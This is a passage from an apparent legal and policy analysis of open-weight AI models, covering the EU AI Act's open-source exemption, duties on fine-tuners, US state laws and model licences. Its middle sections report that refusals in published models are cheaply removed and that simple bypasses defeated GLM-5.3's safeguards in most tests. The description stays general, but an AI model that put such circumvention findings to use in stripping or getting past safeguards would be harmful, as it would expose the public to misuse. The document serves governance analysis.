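Nor does someone who monetises the model, and the Commission counts more than a purchase price. The guidelines treat common arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | Effect on the exemption |
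|---|---|
| Free download, nothing sold | Kept |
| Free download, with optional paid support or a premium version | Kept |
| Free for academics, paid for businesses | Lost |
| Payment for support without which the model does not work | Lost |
| Available only on the developer's own site, for a fee or with paid advertising | Lost |
| Access only in return for personal data, unless strictly for the model's security | Lost |
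| Sale from one microenterprise to another | Kept |

The row on personal data could cause problems for careful publishers. Hugging Face lets publishers require contact details before a download, and some do this to discourage misuse. The guidelines allow checks on users as a reasonable security measure, but a group that also used those details to send a newsletter would risk losing the exemption.

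A group that hosts its model and charges for access keeps the exemption if anyone can also download the weights and run them for free. It loses the exemption if the paid server is the only way to access the model.

Neither the Commission's examples nor *Recital 103*, which explains monetisation, mentions donations. Under the recital, putting a component in an open repository is not monetisation in itself. A donation button beside a free download should not count as monetisation either, since nobody has to pay to use the model. However, a fine-tuner who gives paying subscribers a model two weeks before everyone else is charging for access during those two weeks, and the guidelines do not explain whether the exemption would begin when the model became free.

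The exception for microenterprises, businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, covers transactions between them. A self-employed developer could therefore sell a model to a five-person design studio and keep the exemption, but the exception would not cover a sale to a bank. The exception seems hard to apply to a model on sale to anyone, because the developer cannot know in advance who will buy it.

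### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The exemption is based on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork would supply. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that could cause serious harm on a large scale, because knowing how the model works does not make it safer. *Recital 104* (European Commission online edition) therefore says that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's requirements. Its provider must meet all the duties above and also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

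On the same assumptions as for release B, reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 5.6 million chip-hours and cost roughly $11 million, so volunteers are unlikely to reach it by accident. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include how widely people in the EU use the model, so a volunteer group whose model became very popular could in theory acquire these duties after release, when it could no longer recall the model.

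### The separate exemption for AI systems

Article 2(12) of the Act contains a separate exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It does not cover systems that are high-risk, such as certain hiring tools, or that fall under Article 5, which bans some practices, or Article 50, which requires disclosure. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a chat window.

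Article 50 still covers most of the generative AI systems that hobbyists publish. Its rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The provider of a chatbot must build in a notice telling users that they are dealing with AI, and the provider of an image or text generator must mark its output in a machine-readable form (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. If the student in release A published a complete chat program along with the weights, the program would need the notice even though the model would bring no duties.

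The commercial test gives less protection here as well. Someone can become the provider of an AI system by "putting it into service". The Act defines this as supplying the system directly to a user for first use, or using it oneself, and the definition does not mention commercial activity. A volunteer who sets up a free chatbot for a local school may therefore be its provider. People who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as users.

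The 2026 amendments gave open-source developers of high-risk systems more time to comply. The high-risk rules now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The amendments also let all small and medium-sized businesses without partner or linked firms use a simplified quality management system, which was previously limited to microenterprises. New bans on certain tools for making sexual images apply to open-source systems too.

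### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, test models, demand corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, including volunteer projects, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office has moved from a very cooperative approach to expecting providers to have already checked whether they are covered and prepared their documents. By early December 2026, no request to an individual or volunteer group, or fine on one, had become public.

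Such cases will probably be few, for practical reasons. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the guidelines promise a proportionate approach. A team of that size has more pressing work than pursuing a 13-billion-parameter model that lacks a copyright policy. National authorities, which handle most of the rules on AI systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, according to 高.

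A complaint could still bring a small publisher to the Office's attention. Any person or company can use its complaint tool, and whistleblowers and firms that build on a model have separate channels. But a formal complaint from such a firm must include the provider's point of contact, which a release by a pseudonymous account may not have.

If a case did arise, the Commission could fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a person with no turnover, the ceiling is €15 million. For small businesses that break the rules on AI systems, the Act applies whichever limit is lower, but this rule is in the article on national penalties and does not extend to fines on model providers. A freelancer who earns €60,000 a year could therefore face a maximum fine of €1,800 for leaving the AI notice out of a chatbot, and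 €15 million for not publishing a summary of a model's training content.

A fine of that size against a volunteer is unlikely, because the Commission has to show intent or negligence and consider proportionality. But the EU could have extended the lower cap to model providers in its 2026 amendments and did not.

The Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same definitions can be applied to weights. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, which release B's group could do by deleting its upload. Recall means getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it, which no publisher can do to downloaded copies. Fines for ignoring a request depend on intent or negligence, so a publisher who deleted the files and warned users promptly would have a strong defence.

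### Criticisms of the exemptions

Kazeeva (2026), in the peer-reviewed legal analysis *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act undermines the open-source community and discourages people from contributing to projects based in Europe. One objection is that the Act exempts open-source AI systems without defining them precisely, which Kazeeva believes rewards "openish" products that use the label without granting the freedoms of open source.

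For models, the Commission's guidelines answer much of this. They define the four rights that a licence must grant and list restrictions that disqualify it, so a company cannot claim the exemption with a licence that bars its larger competitors. However, the guidelines do not bind courts or deal with Article 2(12). They also set a lower bar than many open-source developers would. A provider can qualify without releasing its training data or code, both of which Lambert's definition of open source requires. The Commission would reply that this is why the training summary stays compulsory, but a summary cannot replace the data for someone trying to reproduce the model.

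Kazeeva also finds the exemption in Article 2(12) very limited in scope. This criticism is hard to rebut, because the exemption leaves out chatbots and image generators and so does little for the people most likely to need it. The best defence is that the remaining duty is light, because a chatbot notice is a line of text. But machine-readable marking takes more work, and anyone with the source code can remove it.

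The claim that the Act discourages European projects is less convincing for models. The Act applies to anyone who supplies a model on the EU market, so a group gains no legal advantage by moving abroad, and open-source providers outside the EU do not need a representative. The Commission can reach a European volunteer more easily, which may matter to some people. Uncertainty is probably the greater deterrent, since a cautious student may read about fines of up to €15 million and never see the Blue Guide's remark about hobbyists. The Commission could fix this with a short statement that an unpaid individual or group supplying a free model is not engaged in a commercial activity unless there is evidence of a business purpose.

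One could also object that the exemption is too lenient, since it waives test documentation for models because they are open, even though nobody can withdraw them. According to the Act's recitals, openness provides transparency of its own, and anyone who has the weights can indeed test them. However, a small firm that wants to build on release B may lack the skill to do so and would have to rely on whatever the volunteers wrote about the model's limitations. Removing the waiver would give that firm better information, but it would put the heaviest paperwork on the publishers least able to do it, and it would still not require any of them to test for danger before release.

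## Who carries the duties when someone modifies a published model

Most individuals who publish weights start from somebody else's model, so at least two parties shape the result. In release A, a company trained the 8-billion-parameter model and a student fine-tuned it. In release C, a pseudonymous uploader undid part of a leading AI lab's work. Legislators can place duties for a modified model on the original developer, the downstream modifier (a person who changes a model without acting for its developer), both or neither. So far, legislators in the EU and the American states have put nearly all the duties on original developers.

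### The Commission's test for modified models

The AI Act's recitals recognize that fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the person who does so becomes a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines provide a test that starts from product law, under which an overhaul that changes a product's performance, purpose or type may create a new product. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk.

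It is hard to measure whether a modification significantly changes a model, so the European Commission added an indicative criterion based on compute. It expects a significant change when the modifier uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. The Commission reasons that a modification on that scale will involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the training summary. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission also assumes that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

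The threshold is relative because it takes more compute to train a large model than a small one on the same text. By the usual rule of thumb:

original training = 6 × parameters × original tokens

fine-tuning = 6 × parameters × new tokens

Dividing the fine-tuning figure by the original one cancels everything except the two token counts. A fine-tuner therefore crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the size of the model.

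Many original developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models. A modifier who cannot find or estimate that figure uses a fallback threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. Because the fallback uses the minimum compute for each category, it is nearly always stricter than a threshold based on the model's actual compute, so a modifier close to it has a reason to look for the actual figure.

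It can be unclear who modified a closed model, because a customer may fine-tune it through the company's website while the company keeps the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding which of them is the modifier. Someone who downloads a model's weights and changes them clearly has that control.

### What follows for a modifier who crosses the line

A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. The technical documentation describes the changes, and the copyright policy and training summary cover only the new training data. Like any other provider, a modifier who qualified for the open-source exemption would have to provide only the copyright policy and the summary.

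Modifying a model with systemic risk brings much heavier duties. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the same duties as any other provider of such a model. The modifier may argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

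### The test applied to releases A and C

For release A, the company's original training run took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10^23. The student used 4.8 × 10^18.

Suppose the uploader of release C retrained a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. That takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or less if the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do.

| Release | Threshold (FLOP) | Compute used (FLOP) | Times short of the threshold |
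|---|---|---|---|
| A, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^18 | 50,000 |
| A, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 4.8 × 10^18 | about 7,000 |
| C, original has systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^19 | about 55,000 |
| C, original has no systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^19 | about 550 |

Neither the student nor the uploader comes close to the relevant threshold. Under the hardware and price assumptions for release B, the student would need about 135,000 chip-hours, or $270,000, to become a provider. Even if the uploader in release C spent $5,000 on rented chips and all of it counted as training, the total would be about 1/750 of the systemic-risk threshold.

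The criterion does not capture some other changes. Merging two models, for example, uses almost no compute, however much it alters the result. The criterion also works poorly for chains of modifiers. If four people in turn each used 30% of the original developer's compute, none would reach the threshold, although together they would have used more than the developer did.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion today. It describes the rule as forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as people use more compute for modifications.

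### How well compute tracks what a model can do

The one-third rule can miss inexpensive modifications that make a model much more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, which is less than a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts and software that lets a model use tools, do not change the weights, so the study overstates what fine-tuning alone can do. Even so, a significant change in capabilities seems possible far below the one-third threshold.

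Such gains can also surprise the people who train the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Z.ai further trained GLM-5.2 to make it better at finding security flaws. The resulting model, GLM-5.3, also more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of exploiting those flaws, which Z.ai had not intended. The rule on downstream modifiers does not apply to Z.ai, the original developer, but a fine-tuner who rewarded a model in the same way could get a similar surprise.

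The best argument for the Commission's compute threshold is that modifiers can calculate whether they meet it. A student can quickly work out that 100 million tokens is far below a third of 15 trillion. A rule based only on "significant change" would leave thousands of hobbyists guessing whether a better score on medical questions made them providers, and many would probably stop publishing or ignore the rule.

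### Whether the test can reach someone who removes safeguards

Release C exposes a different weakness. Its uploader removed the model's refusals without making it more capable, which may help a criminal more than a lot of extra training would.

The wording of the main test leaves room to treat the removal of a model's refusals as a significant change. The Commission lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, so a change in risk alone should be able to count, and it calls the compute criterion only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers soon after publication, likewise describes significant change as a case-by-case assessment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. On that reading, the Commission could find that somebody who removed the refusals from one of the most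 capable models had made a new model with a different level of systemic risk.

However, the European Commission explains the rule more narrowly in its FAQ. It says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. That wording does not obviously cover a dangerous modification that uses little compute.

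The reasoning in the guidelines also favours the uploader in two ways. First, the Commission moves duties to large-scale modifiers partly because the original provider could not have foreseen the change in risk. But any developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, so that argument would leave the lab responsible for the risk. Second, the Commission does not exempt a model from the systemic-risk category for having safeguards, because it holds that a safeguarded model still poses the risk. If adding safeguards does not take a model out of the category, removing them arguably does not create a new risk either. However, a model can stay in the same category while becoming much more dangerous to the public.

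The Commission would probably not use the test against release C, though the guidelines don't rule it out. It could settle this by making the deliberate removal of safeguards from a systemic-risk model a second indicative criterion.

Even then, the duties might not apply to release C. A free upload by a pseudonymous person probably isn't a commercial activity, so the uploader would not be a provider. Someone who sold subscriptions to the altered model would find it harder to argue that they weren't a provider. If they were one, they would have a duty to reduce the model's risks. Because customers would be paying only for the lack of refusals, the seller could meet that duty only by restoring the refusals or stopping distribution.

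### American state laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also used compute to decide when a modifier should take over responsibility. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible as its developer. For a model at the 10^26 threshold, that is just under a third of the original compute, close to the Commission's figure. But California's threshold was fixed, whereas the Commission's rises with the size of the original training run.

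Below those amounts, SB 1047 would have treated the modified model as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The lab in release C would therefore have had to plan for what the uploader might do. Opponents argued that this would discourage companies from publishing weights, since a company cannot control what strangers do with them. Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, warning that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

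The state laws that followed keep the focus on large developers and drop the special rule for fine-tuners.

| Law | Who has duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million; fine-tuners above 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
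| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

SB 53 counts fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but whether a person is a frontier developer depends only on the compute they have used or intend to use themselves. The compute used by the lab whose model they downloaded does not count. At two dollars a chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million, so the compute threshold alone excludes every individual and volunteer group. The revenue threshold then exempts small companies from the heavier duties.

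Both thresholds measure who can afford compliance. That suits duties such as publishing a safety framework or paying for an audit, which assume an organisation with staff. The thresholds are a much weaker measure of how dangerous a release is. A start-up with $50 million in revenue can publish a very capable model without taking on the heavier duties, and the person who removes the model's refusals has no duties under these laws.

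### Whether safeguards survive modification

How to divide the duties depends on whether the original developer's safeguards still work after someone else modifies the model. On present evidence, they usually fail when someone deliberately tries to remove them.

The most detailed recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, reports that simple ways of bypassing the model's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated settings. The same methods failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The study describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" and concludes that it significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though defenders can use these capabilities too.

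*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a Dutch blogger's commentary on the study, reports that Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish safety testing and strengthen the model. The model refused plainly harmful requests, but Anthropic's team removed most of the refusals for a few thousand dollars, with no loss of ability on science questions. Altered versions appeared online within days of release.

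Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company profits if readers conclude that open models are unsafe. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which sells no competing product, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. This supports Anthropic's claims about the model's ability, though not necessarily its claims about how much difference the release makes.

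Evidence on safeguards also comes from outside Anthropic. Williams and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while largely preserving its abilities. In one, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards by accident. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, count thousands of models on Hugging Face whose uploaders have deliberately removed every safeguard. Hundreds of these derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 after extra safety testing.

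Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss these methods, but report criticism that they either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. For now, legislators should assume that a motivated person can remove any refusals a developer has trained into a published model.

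### Putting duties on modifiers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out three approaches, which a government could combine. One is to regulate modifiers directly. They define a modifier broadly enough to include everyone from a hobbyist to a multinational, and people who change only the software around a model. They would therefore regulate a modifier only if the modification is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and if a duty on the modifier, in addition to the original developer's, would meaningfully reduce the risk.

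A modifier's duties could include registering with an authority, updating the model's documentation, testing the modified model, replacing lost safeguards and reporting incidents. The main advantage of this approach is that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would also know their legal obligations, and governments could use even a simple register to see who is modifying which models.

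The main problem is scale. At the rate Hugging Face counted in the summer, the Qwen models alone gain about 71,000 derivatives a year. Reviewing each one for an hour would take more than forty full-time staff, which is more than the Commission's entire evaluation unit had in August. The burden would fall most heavily on small modifiers. Some would lack the information they need to comply, because the original developer knows more about the model than they do.

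Williams and colleagues suggest three questions to narrow the group:

1. Do the regulations already cover the original model?
2. Has the modifier knowingly or intentionally altered its safeguards in a significant way?
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

Anyone who modifies a covered model and answers yes to either of the last two questions would have to register, then show that the risk is still acceptable or that new measures have reduced it. Reasons for concern under the third question include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in skills relevant to dangerous work, and heavy use of compute. For compute, Williams and colleagues suggest an initial threshold of 10% of the level at which original developers become regulated. In the EU that would be 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's fallback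 threshold for systemic-risk models.

The scheme handles the example releases better than the one-third rule does. If the regulations cover only the most capable models, the first question excludes Release A, because the student's base model is well below that level. Release C clearly falls under the second question, however much compute the uploader used.

The word "knowingly" gives people a reason not to test their models, though. If the student fine-tuned a covered model and found by testing that it now refused fewer harmful requests, the student would know about the damage and might have to register. Another student who made the same model but never tested it would not know. A legislator could avoid penalising the careful student by exempting anyone who tests a model, publishes the result and repairs the drop in refusals before release.

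In principle, a duty on people who modify models would matter a great deal, because the evidence on safeguards shows that refusals are lost at the modification stage. In practice, the people most likely to remove refusals on purpose are also the least likely to register. Vonk calls whoever strips the safeguards out and posts the result "a third party answerable to no one". A registration duty would make that person's conduct unlawful and give hubs a clear reason to act, but it would not by itself reveal who they are.

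### Making original developers plan for modification

The second approach places no duties on modifiers and requires the original developer to reduce the risk that others will make the model dangerous. The regulated parties are then few and usually have staff and money. Many of the measures Williams and colleagues list for this approach work only while the developer still controls the weights.

| Duty on the original developer | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
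|---|---|---|
| Test how far fine-tuning could raise the risk | Works before release | Works before release |
| Allow a safety margin for likely modifications | Works | Works, if set before release |
| Tell modifiers which changes are risky | Works | Reaches those who read it |
| Forbid dangerous changes in the licence | Developer can close the account | Developer must find and pursue the person |
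| Vet people before they modify the model | Works | Covers at most the first download |
| Watch fine-tuning and stop dangerous runs | Works | Impossible |
| Cap the amount of fine-tuning | Works | Impossible |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties are impractical for open models. They also warn that developers may forbid harmless modifications to protect themselves, and that no developer can predict every change strangers will make. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

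Because refusals do not survive modification, developers have to test the model without them before release. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. According to Özcan and colleagues, it delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and published the weights after concluding that the fine-tuned model was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. OpenAI had assumed that people would alter the model, so the hundreds of altered versions that followed do not show that the test failed.

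The weakness of the gpt-oss decision is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and judged the result. OpenAI also compared the model with existing ones, and that baseline rises as models improve, so a series of releases could each add a little risk and all pass. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues propose shared, tiered standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the top tier, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes.

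That proposal would prevent some publications altogether. If the regulator set the tier too low, closed models would be the only ones available for some work, and independent researchers would lose the chance to examine the weights. Delay may also gain little time. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the June 2026 model GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

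Individuals can be original developers too. The volunteers in release B trained their own model, so a rule covering every original developer would require them to test what a hostile fine-tuner could do with it. They could run the test with modest compute, but they would need expertise in cyberattacks or biology to interpret the results. A rule limited to models with systemic risk would exempt them, and a model the size of theirs is unlikely to add much to what criminals can already download.

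### Relying on guidance and ordinary liability

Under the third approach, governments would publish guidance and clarify how existing negligence law applies to people who modify models, without adding binding rules. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers should choose base models whose developers provide documentation, a responsible use policy and a way to report incidents. Modifiers should then update the documentation to reflect their changes, report incidents, and avoid modifications likely to increase risk. If they suspect a modification has increased risk, they should assess the model before releasing it.

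The student could do all of this in a few days. In return, original developers would tell modifiers which changes are risky, recommend tests and number their versions clearly, so that someone investigating an incident could trace a modified model to its source. Clear version numbers would cost a company almost nothing and would help with every other approach.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, had already published similar guidance in 2024, in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chang and Chmielinski. It identifies measures that each party in the chain can take, including the people who adapt models and the services that host them. Spreading the work suits open models because no single party sees the whole chain, but each party can assume that another has done the testing.

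Guidance helps with accidents, because a fine-tuner who weakens a model's refusals without meaning to might well read a checklist and run 500 test requests. Guidance does nothing about release C. Liability has a similar gap, since an injured person must find the uploader and then prove that the modification caused the harm. Unlike regulation, though, liability can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw.

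Williams and colleagues recommend using the approaches in sequence. Governments should issue guidance now and include modification in any duties they place on original developers. They should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate some modifiers if the evidence justifies it. This order is sensible for ordinary releases, where a mistake in the rules would burden thousands of people. It is riskier for the most capable models, because if a regulator waits for a serious incident, the weights will already have been widely copied.

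### The case for burdening neither

It is reasonable to argue that governments should not regulate either party for now. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed a public letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. OpenAI signed later (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*).

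The signatories warned against "premature restrictions". According to 杨's *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a Chinese report on the letter, they argue that open models strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI beyond a few firms. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can hack or misuse them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models would, in their view, make those dangers worse. For specific abuses, such as companies illicitly copying a rival's model by training on its answers, the signatories want targeted legal and commercial remedies.

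The point about invisible failures is a good one, and the researchers who found the weaknesses in GLM-5.3 relied partly on having its weights. But that point does not address someone like the uploader in release C, whom the original developer cannot shut out. The signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, just as Anthropic sells the closed alternative.

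The strongest part of the case against banning open models is how little evidence there is of actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who wrote *Open Language Models*, argued on 6 October 2026 that the debate had gone further than the facts supported. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language account of his argument, reports that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of the GLM-5.3 model, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. Williams and colleagues, who favour more regulation, also found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce".

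But a month is a short time, and an attacker has no reason to announce which model wrote the code. Williams and colleagues suggest that few harms may be on record partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused them, and because journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether someone had altered the underlying model. The lack of known attacks is therefore an argument against a ban or a heavy duty on every fine-tuner, but a much weaker one against testing the most capable models before release, because testing costs little compared with training and comes too late once the weights are public.

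Doing nothing would also leave the evidence as limited as it is now. To learn whether modified models cause harm, investigators would have to record which model an offender used and which model it came from. Hubs could help them, but the uploader in release C can decline to name a parent model.

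## What licences can require of people who pass weights on

An original developer can try to control what others do with a model without new legislation by publishing the weights under a licence. The licence lets the public copy and change the model on certain conditions. Neither party has to be an organisation, so a licence can apply to the student in release A as easily as to a company. However, copyright law may not protect weights, and people often leave out the licence terms when they pass models on.

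### How a licence binds a stranger

Copyright binds everyone, unlike a contract, which binds only the people who agree to it. The owner of a work has the sole right to copy, change and distribute it, so anyone else needs permission. A public licence grants that permission in advance to anyone who keeps to its conditions. A person who breaks a condition is copying without permission, which is infringement.

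The main American precedent for enforcing such conditions is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for configuring the chips in model trains. Matthew Katzer and the company Kamind Associates offered a competing product that contained files from DecoderPro. Katzer and Kamind had left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that DecoderPro's licence required.

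The trial court thought that Katzer had at most broken a promise, which would give Jacobsen a contract claim but not a copyright claim. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met certain terms, and the court read those words as a limit on the permission itself. This mattered because a court is more likely to order the copying to stop under copyright law than under contract law. With only a contract claim, Jacobsen might have won nothing, since both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages for a free program.

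Katzer also argued that someone who gives software away has no economic interest to protect. The court rejected this argument because credit and a record of changes bring a project new users and contributors. It then returned the case to the trial court without deciding whether Katzer had infringed. In principle, volunteers who publish free work can therefore enforce their conditions if copyright covers the work.

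### Four families of licence

The licences on published models fall into four broad families.

| Family | Examples | Limits on use | What someone who passes the model on must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD | None | Include the licence text, copyright notice and credits |
| Copyleft | GPL | None | Share modified versions under the same licence, with source code and no added restrictions |
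| Responsible-use | OpenRAIL-M, BLOOM RAIL | Listed harmful uses | Pass the same restrictions on |
| Company community | Llama, Gemma | Listed uses, sometimes with commercial terms | Usually pass the terms on, and sometimes use a set name |

Permissive licences leave almost no room for safety conditions. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights of use without requiring users to accept anything, and it lists everything a redistributor must do. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, conclude that a separate ban on harmful uses conflicts with the licence, which often overrides it. Alibaba, for example, releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a usage policy on its website, but the model pages do not mention the policy.

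Copyleft licences require people to share what they build. The best known, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to publish its source code, but it is unclear whether a model's source code is its weights, its training code or its training data. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes an analysis by Duan and colleagues in which, on one plausible reading of the GPL, someone could close off a GPL-licensed model without clearly breaking the licence. No court has tested that reading.

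Responsible-use licences forbid a list of specific uses. The best known are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). The version attached to the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids, among other things, using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A later Stable Diffusion licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

These licences pass their terms on as copyleft does, but they apply the method to restrictions on use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's own code has a different licence. If everyone complied, a ban on medical advice would still apply to a model however many people had fine-tuned it in turn.

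Company community licences mix safety rules with business ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence incorporates an acceptable use policy and requires developers who build on the model to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its output to improve any competing language model. Moonshot AI calls its licence for Kimi K2.5 a modified MIT licence. A user quoted the added clause in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. It requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the model's name, and it covers "any derivative works".

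Most popular models have no restrictions on use. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% had a use policy mentioned on their page or in their licence. Restrictions may be becoming more common, though. Longpre and colleagues found that open-use licences were losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with use policies.

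People who merge two models have to satisfy both licences, which is sometimes impossible. The GPL forbids adding the kind of restrictions that a RAIL licence requires, so a hobbyist who averages the weights of a GPL model and a RAIL model has no obvious way to license the result.

### Whether copyright covers weights

All of this assumes that someone owns a copyright in the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that in the United States probably nobody does. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office looks for a person who had creative control over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. Developers choose the training data and method, but an algorithm sets the weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights serve only to make a model work.

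The best argument that copyright covers weights is that courts protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers people cannot read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates a program a human wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a human wrote. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but this hardly helps the developer, because users can run the weights with other software. No US court has settled whether weights are copyrightable, but Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, also says they probably are not.

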